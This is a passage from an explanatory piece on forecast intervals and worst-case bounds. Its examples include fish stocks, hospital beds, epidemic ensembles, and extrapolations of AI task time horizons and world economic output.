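The normal distribution based on past errors was best or second best for 14 of the 18 quantities, and it scored significantly better than the scenarios for all 18. With at most about 30 past errors, the exact percentiles are unreliable, and a smooth curve with the right width works better, though it may still understate the chance of extreme errors.

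Unshifted percentiles did poorly because they correct for past bias, which helps only if the bias continues. It continued for coal production and household energy use, but for the other 16 quantities, the correction made the reference case less accurate. The agency forecast coal prices, for example, too high for years and then too low for years. In Lee and Scholtes's simulation the bias was constant, so correcting for it worked well. A forecaster who doubts that her bias is constant can keep the interval centred on her forecast and set its width using the root mean squared error, which is larger when past forecasts were biased.

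Past errors also show how uncertainty grows with the horizon, without requiring any assumption about the process. The table gives the standard deviations of the errors, which Kaack and colleagues calculated from outlooks up to 2016. Price errors are on the log scale, and the rest are shares of the actual value. If errors grew in proportion to √h, they would be 3.5 times as large at 12 years as at one year.

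| Quantity | 1 year | 4 years | 9 years | 12 years | 12 years relative to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price | 0.227 | 0.530 | 0.893 | 0.988 | 4.4 |
| Natural gas price | 0.219 | 0.534 | 0.761 | 0.770 | 3.5 |
| Petroleum consumption | 0.022 | 0.060 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 6.5 |
| Oil production | 0.050 | 0.131 | 0.132 | 0.167 | 3.3 |
| Natural gas consumption | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.124 | 0.129 | 3.1 |

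Errors in forecasts of natural gas consumption follow the √h rule almost exactly for nine years. Errors for petroleum consumption grow much faster, as they would if the forecasts often had the wrong growth rate. Extending the one-year petroleum error with √h would give 0.076 at 12 years, about half the actual figure. For an oil price forecast of $80 nine years ahead, the table implies a 95% interval of about $14 to $460. That is too wide to help much in planning an oil field, but it reflects how poor these forecasts have been.

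The comparison with the scenarios is convincing because 14% is so low, but the ranking of the four methods is less certain. The test outlooks cover little more than a decade, with 11 errors per quantity two years ahead and only five nine years ahead. Many of those errors reflect the same events, such as the boom in US oil and gas production, but the significance tests treated them as independent.

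### Few errors at long horizons

The method works best where outcomes arrive quickly. Even with energy outlooks going back to 1982, Kaack and colleagues had only 19 errors for forecasts 12 years ahead and one for 21 years ahead. The 19 forecast periods overlap so much that together they span fewer than three separate 12-year periods.

An 80% interval from percentiles needs nine separate errors instead of the 39 needed for a 95% interval, which is another reason to publish the 80% interval. The forecaster can also pool errors from similar series, as Farmer and Lafond did for technologies. Or she can measure errors at short horizons and use a formula to extend them to longer ones, but then she again has to decide whether shocks accumulate.

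If the process changes over time, she has to choose how many past errors to use. Suppose she has 20, and the typical error doubled from 0.10 to 0.20 halfway through. Using all 20 gives a standard deviation of about 0.16, so her nominal 95% interval covers only 88% of outcomes. If she uses only the last five, her estimate is right on average but very imprecise, and the correct multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.57. Kaack and colleagues tried giving more weight to the most relevant past errors, but this only sometimes improved the unshifted percentiles. Reweighting also can't account for a kind of break that isn't in the record.

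Errors grouped by horizon also don't show how one year's error is related to the next year's. The forecaster can give a range for the fish stock in three years and another for the stock in ten, but she can't work out from these ranges the chance that it falls below 80 at some point in between. To estimate that, she needs simulated paths, which she can rescale so that their spread at each horizon matches the spread of her past errors.

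## Reporting simulated extremes and worst-case bounds

Simulated paths cover every year of a forecast, and forecasters often pick one figure from them as the "worst case". That phrase has at least four meanings. The table applies each to the fish stock, where the worst case is a low number. In every row but the last, the forecaster treats the growth rate as known, so only the yearly shocks vary.

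| What people call the worst case | Question it answers | Fish stock in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A far percentile at one date, here the 2.5th | What level has a 2.5% chance of being too high for year ten? | 140 |
| The most extreme simulated path | How low did this particular simulation go? | About 117 with 100 runs, 77 with 10,000 |
| The lower edge of a 95% band for the whole path | What range has a 95% chance of containing the stock in all ten years? | 116 |
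| A bound over a set of assumptions, here growth rates from 5.8% to 14.4% | How low is the 2.5th percentile if the least favourable growth rate is the true one? | 94 |

The bound of 94 uses the lower end of the confidence interval for the growth rate. If the forecaster instead draws a growth rate at random for each run, as in the earlier simulations, the 2.5th percentile is 125, because most runs have a growth rate above that lower end.

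### Why the most extreme run is not a probability

The lowest of 10,000 runs is lower than the lowest of 100 only because there are more runs. For normally distributed outcomes, the highest or lowest value is on average 2.5 standard deviations from the mean in 100 runs and 3.9 in 10,000. With a million runs, the fish forecaster's "worst case" would drop to about 56. San José State University has a page of simulations illustrating how extremes grow with the number of runs. For any unbounded distribution, this growth has no limit.

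Knowing the number of runs helps a little, because if the model is right, the real outcome has on average a 1 in 101 chance of falling below the lowest of 100 runs. But the true chance depends on how low that run happened to be. In nine out of ten sets of 100 runs, it is between 0.05% and 3%, which is too wide a range to plan with. The estimate of a percentile becomes more stable as the forecaster adds runs, so she should report the 1st percentile if she wants a level with a 1% chance of a worse outcome.

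### Why date-by-date percentiles understate peaks

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with some disease today. The logarithm of that number follows a random walk with no drift, and the weekly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.10. After 16 weeks the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.40, and the 95% interval runs from 46 to 219 patients.

The chance of ending above 219 is 2.5%, but the chance of exceeding 219 at some point during the 16 weeks is about 5%. Because the walk has no drift, a path that reaches 219 is equally likely to finish above or below it, so for every path that ends above 219, another crosses it and comes back down. The factor of two is exact if the number changes continuously. If the hospital counts its patients only once a week, it misses some brief crossings, and the chance of seeing a count above 219 is about 3.5%.

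The gap is smaller for a quantity with strong upward drift, which usually peaks near the end. It can be much larger for an epidemic, which rises and falls. Suppose every simulated epidemic fills 4,000 beds in its peak week and far fewer in all other weeks, and the peak is equally likely to fall in any of 50 weeks. In any one week, only 2% of the runs peak. A 95% interval leaves out the top 2.5% of runs, so its upper limit stays far below 4,000 in every week, even though every run reaches 4,000.

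*Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020; published in *Nature Physics* in 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary island, Transmithaca, whose epidemiologists know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. Their date-by-date summary leads the islanders to prepare for a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 infections, but every simulated epidemic peaks above 4,000.

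They also found that summarising each date separately understated the peaks in Danish COVID-19 projections from 2020. In an ensemble of 500 curves for daily hospital admissions, which assumed that Danes would stop social distancing, 67% of the peaks were above the 75th percentile for their date. If the curves never crossed, 25% of peaks would be above it. The figures were 54% and 38% in two ensembles with more favourable assumptions. These percentages measure how often the summary understated a peak, but not by how much. The Danish model was deterministic with varied parameters, so the problem doesn't depend on process noise. Adding noise to a forecast won't fix it if the forecaster still summarises each date separately.

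Averaging simulated epidemics date by date can also misrepresent their shape. In *Estimating Consensus Epidemic Trajectories via a Constrained Power Fréchet Mean*, Tomo, Tamano and Yoneoka (2026) simulated epidemics with parameter estimates from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Each simulated epidemic had one peak, but the date-by-date mean and median had flattened peaks or several peaks. Their method shifts the curves in time to line up the peaks, then finds a single curve that obeys the equations for how infections develop. This gives a more realistic central curve but doesn't provide a range.

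Nobody can recover the missing information from the date-by-date intervals. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, prove that infinitely many sets of paths can have the same distribution at every date and still give different probabilities for events that depend on the whole path. Suppose demand has a 2.5% chance of exceeding capacity in each of 12 months. The chance of at least one shortage is 2.5% if high demand always lasts all year, but 26% if the months are independent. Two-thirds of the forecasting networks that Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed produced only single values or a separate distribution for each date.

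### Ranking whole curves

Juul and colleagues propose ranking entire curves from most to least central. One version works as follows:

1. Draw some curves at random from the ensemble, for example 50.
2. Mark the area between the lowest and highest of them at each date.
3. Give a point to every curve in the ensemble that stays inside this area the whole time.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 100, and rank the curves by their points.
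5. Plot the area covered by the most central 50% or 90% of curves.

In this version, a curve earns a point only if it stays inside the area on every date. In other versions, a curve earns credit for each date it spends inside, with more credit for the near future, or the forecaster ranks the curves by peak height. These rankings produce different plots from the same ensemble, and Juul and colleagues don't settle which is best, so a forecaster has to state which one she used.

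They also suggest counting how often a specific event occurs instead of reporting a range. In the Danish ensemble, fewer than 1% of curves had at least 400 new patients a day for 40 days in a row. This count is probably more useful to a hospital manager than any shaded area, and it doesn't require choosing how to rank the curves.

Modellers can count how often an extreme total occurs only if they keep their simulated paths. The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub, which combined projections from several teams, began collecting paths instead of percentiles in mid-2022. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, examined 5,920 paths for Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain. In 10% of them, total cases or deaths exceeded the previous year's, which could not have been calculated from weekly percentiles.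 The 10% combines countries, outcomes and policy scenarios, so it isn't the probability of a worse year in any one country.

### A band for the whole path

Some decisions need a range that holds on every date at once. A dam manager scheduling a week of water releases, for example, needs the flow to stay within limits on all seven days. Ordinary 95% intervals joined together contain the whole path less than 95% of the time, as the monthly sales forecasts at the start showed. The shortfall is smaller in a random walk, because neighbouring values are similar and so misses cluster in the same paths, but the fish stock still has only an 81% chance of staying inside all ten of its yearly intervals.

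Perez-Diaz and colleagues give a simple way to build a proper band from simulated paths:

1. At each date, compute the mean and standard deviation of the simulated values.
2. For each path, find its greatest distance from the mean at any date, measured in that date's standard deviations.
3. Find the 95th percentile of these greatest distances.
4. At every date, extend the band that many standard deviations either side of the mean.

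The software package in *dsp* (2026) uses the same method for the estimated history of a changing parameter. For the fish stock with a known growth rate, the multiplier increases from 1.96 to about 2.56, which widens the range in year ten from 140–482 to 116–582.

A forecaster without simulated paths can use the *Bonferroni correction*, which *Joint Prediction Regions for time-series models* (2024) explains. It divides the 5% chance of a miss equally among the dates. With ten dates, each interval becomes a 99.5% interval with a multiplier of 2.81, which gives a range of 107 to 630 in year ten. This band is wider than necessary because the correction has to work however misses on different dates are related. *The Simulacrum* (2026) instead proposes training a neural network on the worst error along each path rather than the average error.

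### Müller and Watson's long-run intervals

All these ranges assume that the persistence of the shocks is known, although a short record is often not enough to estimate it. Müller and Watson's intervals, used earlier in the long-run economic hindcasts, are worst-case bounds over different degrees of persistence.

Müller and Watson forecast a series' average over a long period, such as economic growth over the next 25 years. They reduce the past data to its mean and 12 weighted averages that capture only slow movements. They consider processes ranging from ones in which growth tends to make up for past shortfalls to ones in which the growth rate itself is a random walk.

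A Bayesian forecaster would average over these processes. Her 90% interval would then contain the outcome 90% of the time on average, but Müller and Watson calculate that its coverage falls to 81% for some of the processes. They therefore widen the interval until its coverage is at least 90% for every process, while keeping its average width as small as they can.

To find this interval, they search for the *least favourable distribution*, the mixture of processes for which adequate coverage is hardest to achieve. If an interval designed for that mixture also has at least 90% coverage for each process separately, no shorter interval can achieve that coverage for every process. The mixture puts most of its weight on series in which large, short-lived fluctuations hide a slowly wandering average. Such series look stable in a short record but are hard to forecast far ahead.

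The table compares three of their methods. The forecasts are for average yearly growth in US output per person from 2014 to 2039. The coverage figures come from hindcasts that used 260 days of data to forecast the average interest rate on three-month Treasury bills over the next 130 days.

| Assumption about persistence | 90% interval for US growth | Coverage of nominal 90% intervals for interest rates |
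|---|---|---|
| Shocks to the series fade quickly | 0.9% to 3.0% | 24% |
| Average over the family, with d, the main measure of persistence, equally likely anywhere in its range | 0.7% to 3.0% | 73% |
| At least 90% coverage for every process in the family | −0.3% to 3.0% | 85% |

Growth of 0.9% a year would make output per person 25% higher after 25 years, while −0.3% would make it 7% lower. The lower limit falls because the last method allows for the slow growth after the 2008 crisis to persist. The upper limit doesn't change. The three methods give nearly the same 67% interval, so the choice of method matters mainly for someone planning for bad outcomes.

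The interest-rate hindcasts contain 115 non-overlapping periods, enough to show that 24% is far too low. The 85% is close to the target but probably slightly below it. *Long-Term Prediction Intervals of Economic Time Series*, by Chudý, Karmakar and Wu, compares Müller and Watson's intervals with those of a simpler method on US stock data. For average returns, Müller and Watson's intervals were wider and covered more outcomes. For the volatility of returns, the result was reversed.

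These intervals protect only against the processes in the family. They don't allow for lasting changes in the size of the shocks. In simulations with large, frequent changes of this kind, coverage of the 90% intervals fell to 79%. The intervals can also be too wide. Müller and Watson used US data from 1901 to 1946 to forecast average growth over the following 46 years, assuming that shocks to growth fade quickly. The 67% interval was 0.1% to 3.7%. Growth was much steadier after the war, and with the postwar shock size the interval would have been 1.3% to 2.4%. Actual growth was 2.1%.

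### Bounds from scenarios and from several models

Many organisations bound their forecasts less formally, with an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. The US Social Security Administration, for example, publishes low-cost and high-cost scenarios for the economy. In a 2021 version of their study, Lunsford and West compared the 25-year scenarios with 68% intervals from their models. The two roughly agreed for economic growth, but the scenarios were narrower for inflation and long-term interest rates. A reader who treated the scenarios as worst cases would therefore be surprised more often than expected, since even a 68% interval should miss almost one time in three.

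When several models supply the assumptions, the bound depends on how the forecaster combines them. Sherratt and colleagues compared two methods for weekly COVID-19 cases in Spain. When they pooled all the simulated paths, the upper limit of the 98% interval averaged 1,016 cases per 100,000 people. When they took the median of the three models' limits, it averaged 173, because the median doesn't depend on how high the highest limit is. Paths with sustained high case numbers over the winter later fitted the data badly, so the higher limit wasn't necessarily the better forecast. But nobody knew this in July 2022, and a planner who saw only the lower limit would not have known that one of the models allowed for a much larger wave.

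### Choosing how much capacity to prepare

The right number for a planner depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the hospital must decide now how many beds to prepare for the next 16 weeks, and being one bed short at the peak is 9 times as bad as having one bed too many. Another bed is worth preparing as long as 9 times the chance that it will be needed exceeds the chance that it won't, which is true when the chance that it will be needed is above 10%. The hospital should therefore prepare enough beds to meet the 90th percentile of *peak* demand.

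The table uses the random walk described above, with 100 patients today and continuous changes in demand.

| Basis for the decision | Beds | Chance of a shortage | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 100 | Nearly 100% | 378 |
| 90th percentile in week 16 | 167 | 20% | 101 |
| 90th percentile of the peak | 193 | 10% | 89 |
| 97.5th percentile in week 16 | 219 | 5% | 96 |
| Highest peak in 10,000 runs | About 500 | Less than 0.01% | About 358 |

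Using the week-16 percentile doubles the chance of a shortage but raises the expected cost by only 13%. Preparing for the most extreme run costs four times as much as the best choice, nearly as much as preparing for the median. The best percentile depends on the costs. If a missing bed cost 99 times as much as an unused one, the hospital should prepare for the 99th percentile of the peak, or about 280 beds.

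### Whether wide ranges discourage action

In Paula Park's SciDev.Net article about King and colleagues' Ebola paper, the biologist and statistician Ben Bolker worried that uncertainty can deter policymakers from strong, early action. If modellers had expressed great uncertainty about Ebola, he said, the response might have been, "We didn't know enough to make it worth acting." He still thought that forecasts with reliable statements of uncertainty would leave people better off. King answered that attention to uncertainty helps people prepare rationally for a range of likely scenarios.

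Bolker was describing what officials might have done and gave no evidence that they did it. The concern is still reasonable, but the hospital example helps answer it. When a shortage would do more harm than spare capacity, greater uncertainty is a reason to prepare more. If the weekly shocks were twice as large, the median forecast would still be 100 patients, but the best number of beds would rise from 193 to 373. A falsely narrow range would therefore lead the hospital to prepare too little. For other decisions, greater uncertainty can be a reason to do less, such as when considering an expensive plant that would be useless if demand stayed low.

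The forecaster can also report the probability of the event that matters. A forecast of "between 46 and 219 patients in 16 weeks" gives a manager little idea what to do. For a hospital with 120 beds, the same simulation gives a 65% chance of running out of beds at some point, which is a clear reason to act now. Officials may still not respond, but they can't justify that by saying the forecast was too vague.

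### What a simulated bound cannot include

More runs make estimates of the model's behavior more precise, but they can't produce events that the model leaves out. The disease described earlier has a 2% chance each year of killing half the fish, so the chance of at least one outbreak in ten years is 18%. In a simulation with only the ordinary shocks, the chance that the stock halves in any single year of the ten is less than one in a trillion, so the forecaster could run it a million times and never see such a collapse.

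In June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest broke all previous records. Zeder, Sippel and colleagues, in *The Effect of a Short Observational Record*, report that statistical estimates from data up to the year before had implied that such temperatures were impossible in the current climate. These estimates come from fitting a distribution to past extremes, and the fitted distribution can have a maximum. In earlier tests with simulated climates, Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2022) found that temperatures exceeded the estimated maximum in a large fraction of cases, mostly while the climate was changing. The short record and the chosen method had therefore often ruled out temperatures that could occur.

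Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend checking whole-path bands against data that wasn't used to build the model, and widening them if too many paths leave the bands. Long forecasts rarely have enough data for this check. Each past path counts only once, however many dates it contains, so the conformal method described earlier needs 19 separate paths for a 95% band. For a single fish stock, 19 ten-year paths would require 190 years of forecasts.

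The forecaster can instead report an excluded event and its consequences separately. If she knows of the disease but can't estimate its probability, she can give one interval of 125 to 540 for ten years without an outbreak, and another of 62 to 270 for ten years with one outbreak and no recovery. The fishery can then decide whether it could survive the lower range, without treating 125 as the worst that could happen.

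## Intervals around forecasts of AI progress and economic growth

Many forecasts of AI progress fit a straight line to a few years of data on a log scale and extend it. The best-known line comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR tracks the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It measures ability and is unrelated to the forecast horizon h. METR published its first extrapolation in March 2025, so 20 months of later results can now be compared with it.

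### What the March 2025 forecast varied

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tested 13 models released since 2019 on 170 software and research tasks that take humans between one second and about 30 hours. For each model, it fitted a curve of success rate against task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon, at 59 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the time horizons gave a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days.

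They then extended the line to a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The central date was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. To get the interval, they altered their data 10,000 times and refitted the line each time, varying:

- the tasks, and each model's attempts at them, drawn again at random from those in the study
- the models, drawn again in the same way
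- the weight given to groups of similar tasks, and one setting of the curve fit
- the human completion times, multiplied by random errors

These all concern the past. Each altered dataset gives one straight line and therefore one date, so the result is a parameter-only ensemble. None of the 10,000 futures has a good or bad year after 2025 or a change in its growth rate.

Kwa and colleagues wrote that their analysis leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, and that these two account for most of their uncertainty. Their interval for the date applies only if the trend continues, which is easy to forget when someone quotes the dates alone.

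Resampling the models captures some of the scatter around the trend line, but it treats their deviations from the line as independent. Advances in AI probably last, because developers build on earlier methods. If so, the deviations are correlated, and the interval for the doubling time is too narrow for the same reason it would be if a forecaster fitted a trend line to a random walk.

### One model's error bar and the interval on the trend

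METR's charts also show an error bar on each model's time horizon. These bars are much wider than the interval on the trend, and they reflect observation noise in each model's score rather than uncertainty about the trend. In an analysis from March 2026, METR said the bars often extend a factor of two in both directions, mainly because the suite has only about 230 tasks and a different selection would give a different score.

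The trend can be more certain than the points on it because some errors affect every model's estimate in the same way. If the tasks in the suite happen to be easy for their length, every model's time horizon is overestimated, but the slope hardly changes. The date when AI reaches a one-month time horizon depends much more on the slope than on the level. Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving every time horizon would delay that date by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

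*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) later supported this distinction. It allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human finished. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The error bars on individual models widened by 14%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift all the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

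The error bars grow when a model's time horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR found that if this model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon would have fallen to nine hours. This is because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

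The error bar is for a model that already exists, and the interval on the trend is for an average growth rate, so neither is a prediction interval for the next record.

### What happened over the next 20 months

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A time horizon of one hour in March 2025 would grow to about 7 hours by November 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and to 32 hours if it doubled every four. The 2025 paper gave no interval for November 2026, but its doubling times imply the forecasts in this table.

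| Doubling time used | Days | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the 95% interval | 249 | 5.4 hours |
| Main estimate, models from 2019 to 2025 | 212 | 7.3 hours |
| Fast end of the 95% interval | 171 | 11.8 hours |
| Models from 2023 to 2025, without the shortest tasks | 191 | 9.1 hours |
| Models from 2024 only | 104 | 58 hours |
| Reported outcome | 128 (implied) | 27 hours |

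The outcome is more than twice the upper limit implied by the main trend. If the first and last time horizons each have an independent measurement error of up to a factor of two, the 95% interval widens to about 2.5 to 21 hours, but the outcome is still above it.

The two ends of this comparison use different tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. The 27-hour figure is for the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and nobody knows exactly what the same models would score on an ideal extension of the old suite. But even if the new tasks overstate the time horizon by a factor of two, the outcome would be 13.5 hours, still above 11.8.

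The forecast date for one-month AI now also looks late. Going from 27 to 167 hours takes 2.6 more doublings, which at 3.6 months each puts one-month AI around September 2027. If the doubling time returned at once to the old seven months, one-month AI would come around June 2028, still before the 80% interval begins. The doubling time would have to lengthen to about nine months for the date to fall inside the interval.

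### Shocks, a faster trend and the choice of years

Random shocks could explain some of the miss. Suppose the shocks to yearly growth have a standard deviation of 0.44 doublings. At the seven-month trend, the time horizon would grow between 2.4-fold and 4.5-fold in about two years out of three. With shocks of that size and the measurement errors above, 27 hours would lie at the edge of the 95% interval. Shocks this large are not absurd for a field with a few major releases a year, but their size was chosen here to fit the outcome.

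A change in the drift fits the sequence of estimates better than independent shocks, which should slow progress as often as they speed it up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The November 2026 figure is equivalent to about 110 days. On its own, this is modest evidence, because three faster periods in a row would happen by chance one time in eight, and the estimates share data and come from different task suites.

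The case is stronger because the acceleration has known causes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that several measures of AI capability clearly accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These models learn partly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so the speed-up may not extend to other work. More recently, AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR's assessment of the developer Anthropic, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

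That interval describes a current growth rate and is not a forecast. It is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Kwa and colleagues had discussed both causes in 2025. They thought training models to act over many steps would probably speed up the trend, and they expected substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. They also thought limits on computing power could slow progress. They left all of these effects out of their simulation. A simple way to include them would have been to let the drift wander, as in the earlier simulation of the fish stock.

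A different fitting period could have closed the gap or reversed it. In the table, the trend fitted to models from 2024 alone gives 58 hours, about twice the outcome, and the trend fitted to models from 2019 on gives 7. Kwa and colleagues reported the faster 2024 trend and calculated that it would put half the probability for one-month AI in 2027 and early 2028. They had much less confidence in it because it rested on only six models. That was reasonable at the time, but the interval from the long trend did not account for their uncertainty about which trend to use. An ensemble that drew half its runs from each trend would have comfortably included 27 hours.

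The choice of tasks matters about as much. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. Over 20 months, one hour grows to 13 hours at the first rate and 25 at the second. The 25-hour figure nearly matches the outcome, but it is not a March 2025 forecast because the data behind it include most of that year.

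Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Several models from 2023 and 2024 had time horizons in that easier range, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was. This can't explain the fast growth after March 2025, because the leading models had already passed that range.

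### Forecasters who expected a change of pace

Curves other than an exponential also fit the early data. In early 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that its inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had more than twice the time horizon of the previous record holder, released two and a half months earlier. According to METR, such fits are unreliable because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

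*METR Time Horizons*, a post from the same period, predicted a slowdown for a different reason. It estimated current growth at ten times a year and expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Growth of ten times a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same figure METR reported in November. Growth had therefore not slowed by then, but the prediction runs through 2027.

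Forecasts have also overestimated AI progress. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. If those percentiles come from a normal distribution on the log scale, her 95% interval was about 8 to 75 hours. Extrapolating from the five-hour record at the time with the 2025 paper's interval for the doubling time would have given only 15 to 25 hours.

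By March, after seeing Opus 4.6, Cotra considered her forecast much too low and guessed more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. The 27 hours reported in November is much closer to her original forecast. At the current pace the figure would be about 35 hours by the end of the year, which is inside her original range. The comparison is loose because the tasks have changed, and her guess of more than 100 hours might have been right for the old tasks. Still, a forecaster who overhauls her forecast after one surprising score with an error bar from 5 to 66 hours may be reacting mostly to observation noise.

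### Capability scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, combines many benchmarks to avoid depending on one task suite. It gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit the published results. This puts models that were never tested on the same benchmark on one scale, and a forecaster can extend the trend in their scores.

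The paper's interval for this trend is for the growth rate, so it has the same limitation as the range of 106 to 114 for the fish stock. Combining benchmarks reduces the measurement error in each score, but it can't make next year's research more predictable or protect the forecast against a change of drift. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses this approach, was among the measures in which Epoch AI looked for acceleration. A narrow interval around the average rate before 2024 would have predicted the later rate poorly.

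### The AI 2027 models

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, came with a forecast of when AI would match the best human programmers at much lower cost. One of its two models extends the trend in METR's time horizons. Each run draws a doubling time for the horizon, the horizon that the AI would need, and allowances for other obstacles, then calculates a date. The second model starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and draws the time needed to close each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work.

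These draws cover far more than the resampling in the METR paper, including how much AI will speed up AI research. But the values drawn at the start of a run determine its whole path, with no new shock each month or year, so the models are parameter-only. Their parameter ranges are wide and come largely from the forecasters' judgement.

Some runs also use a faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to a finite total:

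**time until the time horizon is infinite = first doubling time / 0.10**

If the first doubling takes five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value. A target 15 doublings away takes about 40 months to reach on this curve. Starting a thousand times lower adds ten doublings but delays the target by only seven months. On an ordinary exponential with a five-month doubling time, the same change would delay it by 50 months.

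The pseudonymous physicist titotal criticized this part of the forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), objecting that the curve makes the starting point almost irrelevant. titotal also objected that every such run assumed each doubling took 10% less time than the last, although little evidence supports that number. If the reduction were only 5%, the curve would reach infinity in 100 months instead of 50. titotal also drew several other curves that fitted METR's data about as well and led to very different futures.

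Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied for himself and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. He accepted some of the mistakes and paid titotal a bounty for finding them, but maintained that there was a serious possibility of such programmers by 2027. He first wrote that the criticisms would not move their median date much, but later added that the resulting changes plausibly would. He also argued that no better forecast existed. Even if that is true, it doesn't make the interval reliable, because the best available model can still leave out much of the error.

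The AI Futures Project replaced these models in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which simulates how computing power, automated coding and the quality of research decisions feed back into progress. Like the earlier models, it draws parameters for each run and then solves fixed equations, according to its documentation. It forecast full automation of coding several years later than the April models had. Too little had changed in the world in those eight months to explain most of the shift, so most of it reflects the choice of model. Neither set of simulations could account for uncertainty about that choice.

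Adding yearly shocks would widen such forecasts much more at one year ahead than at several years ahead. At seven months per doubling, the time horizon takes 52 months to grow from one hour to 167 hours. If the forecaster's 80% range for the doubling time extends a factor of 1.5 either way, the shocks of 0.44 doublings a year used above would widen her interval for the date it reaches 167 hours by about 7%. They would widen the METR paper's narrower interval by about 21%. For the time horizon one year ahead, they would make the METR trend's interval nearly three times as wide. A forecaster looking one year ahead should therefore add shocks first, while someone forecasting five years ahead has more to gain from letting the growth rate change and using several models.

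### Roodman's model of world output

A forecast can include both parameter uncertainty and shocks and still be badly wrong. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, fits a random process to estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His simulations include both sources of uncertainty, drawing different parameter values and adding random shocks along each path. They put an economic explosion, in which output becomes infinite, at 2047, plus or minus 16 years.

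The explosion comes from the assumption that a larger economy grows faster, for instance because it supports more people who have ideas. Without the shocks, a simplified version is:

**growth rate = s × outputᴮ**

**years until explosion = 1 / (B × current growth rate)**

Here s is a constant, and B sets how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, growth is an ordinary exponential and the explosion never happens. If B is 0.5, an economy four times as large grows twice as fast. For the explosion to happen 28 years after 2019, the world economy would then have had to be growing at about 7% a year in 2019. It was growing at about 3%, which would put the explosion in the 2080s even if the formula were right.

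Roodman applied the percentile check to his own model, forecasting each observation from the one before. Most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles, where only a fifth should, so the predicted ranges were too wide for much of history. This may not reflect how real economies behaved, because the ancient figures are rough reconstructions and probably much smoother than the truth. The recent data are better, but the model fits them less well. Output grew faster than predicted in the 19th century and has grown more slowly than predicted since 1990.

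Independent shocks rarely produce errors that stay on one side for decades. The model can explain the Industrial Revolution only as a run of good luck and the period since 1990 only as a run of bad luck. A structural explanation is at least as plausible. For example, population growth has slowed as incomes have risen, so a larger economy no longer leads to more people the way it once did.

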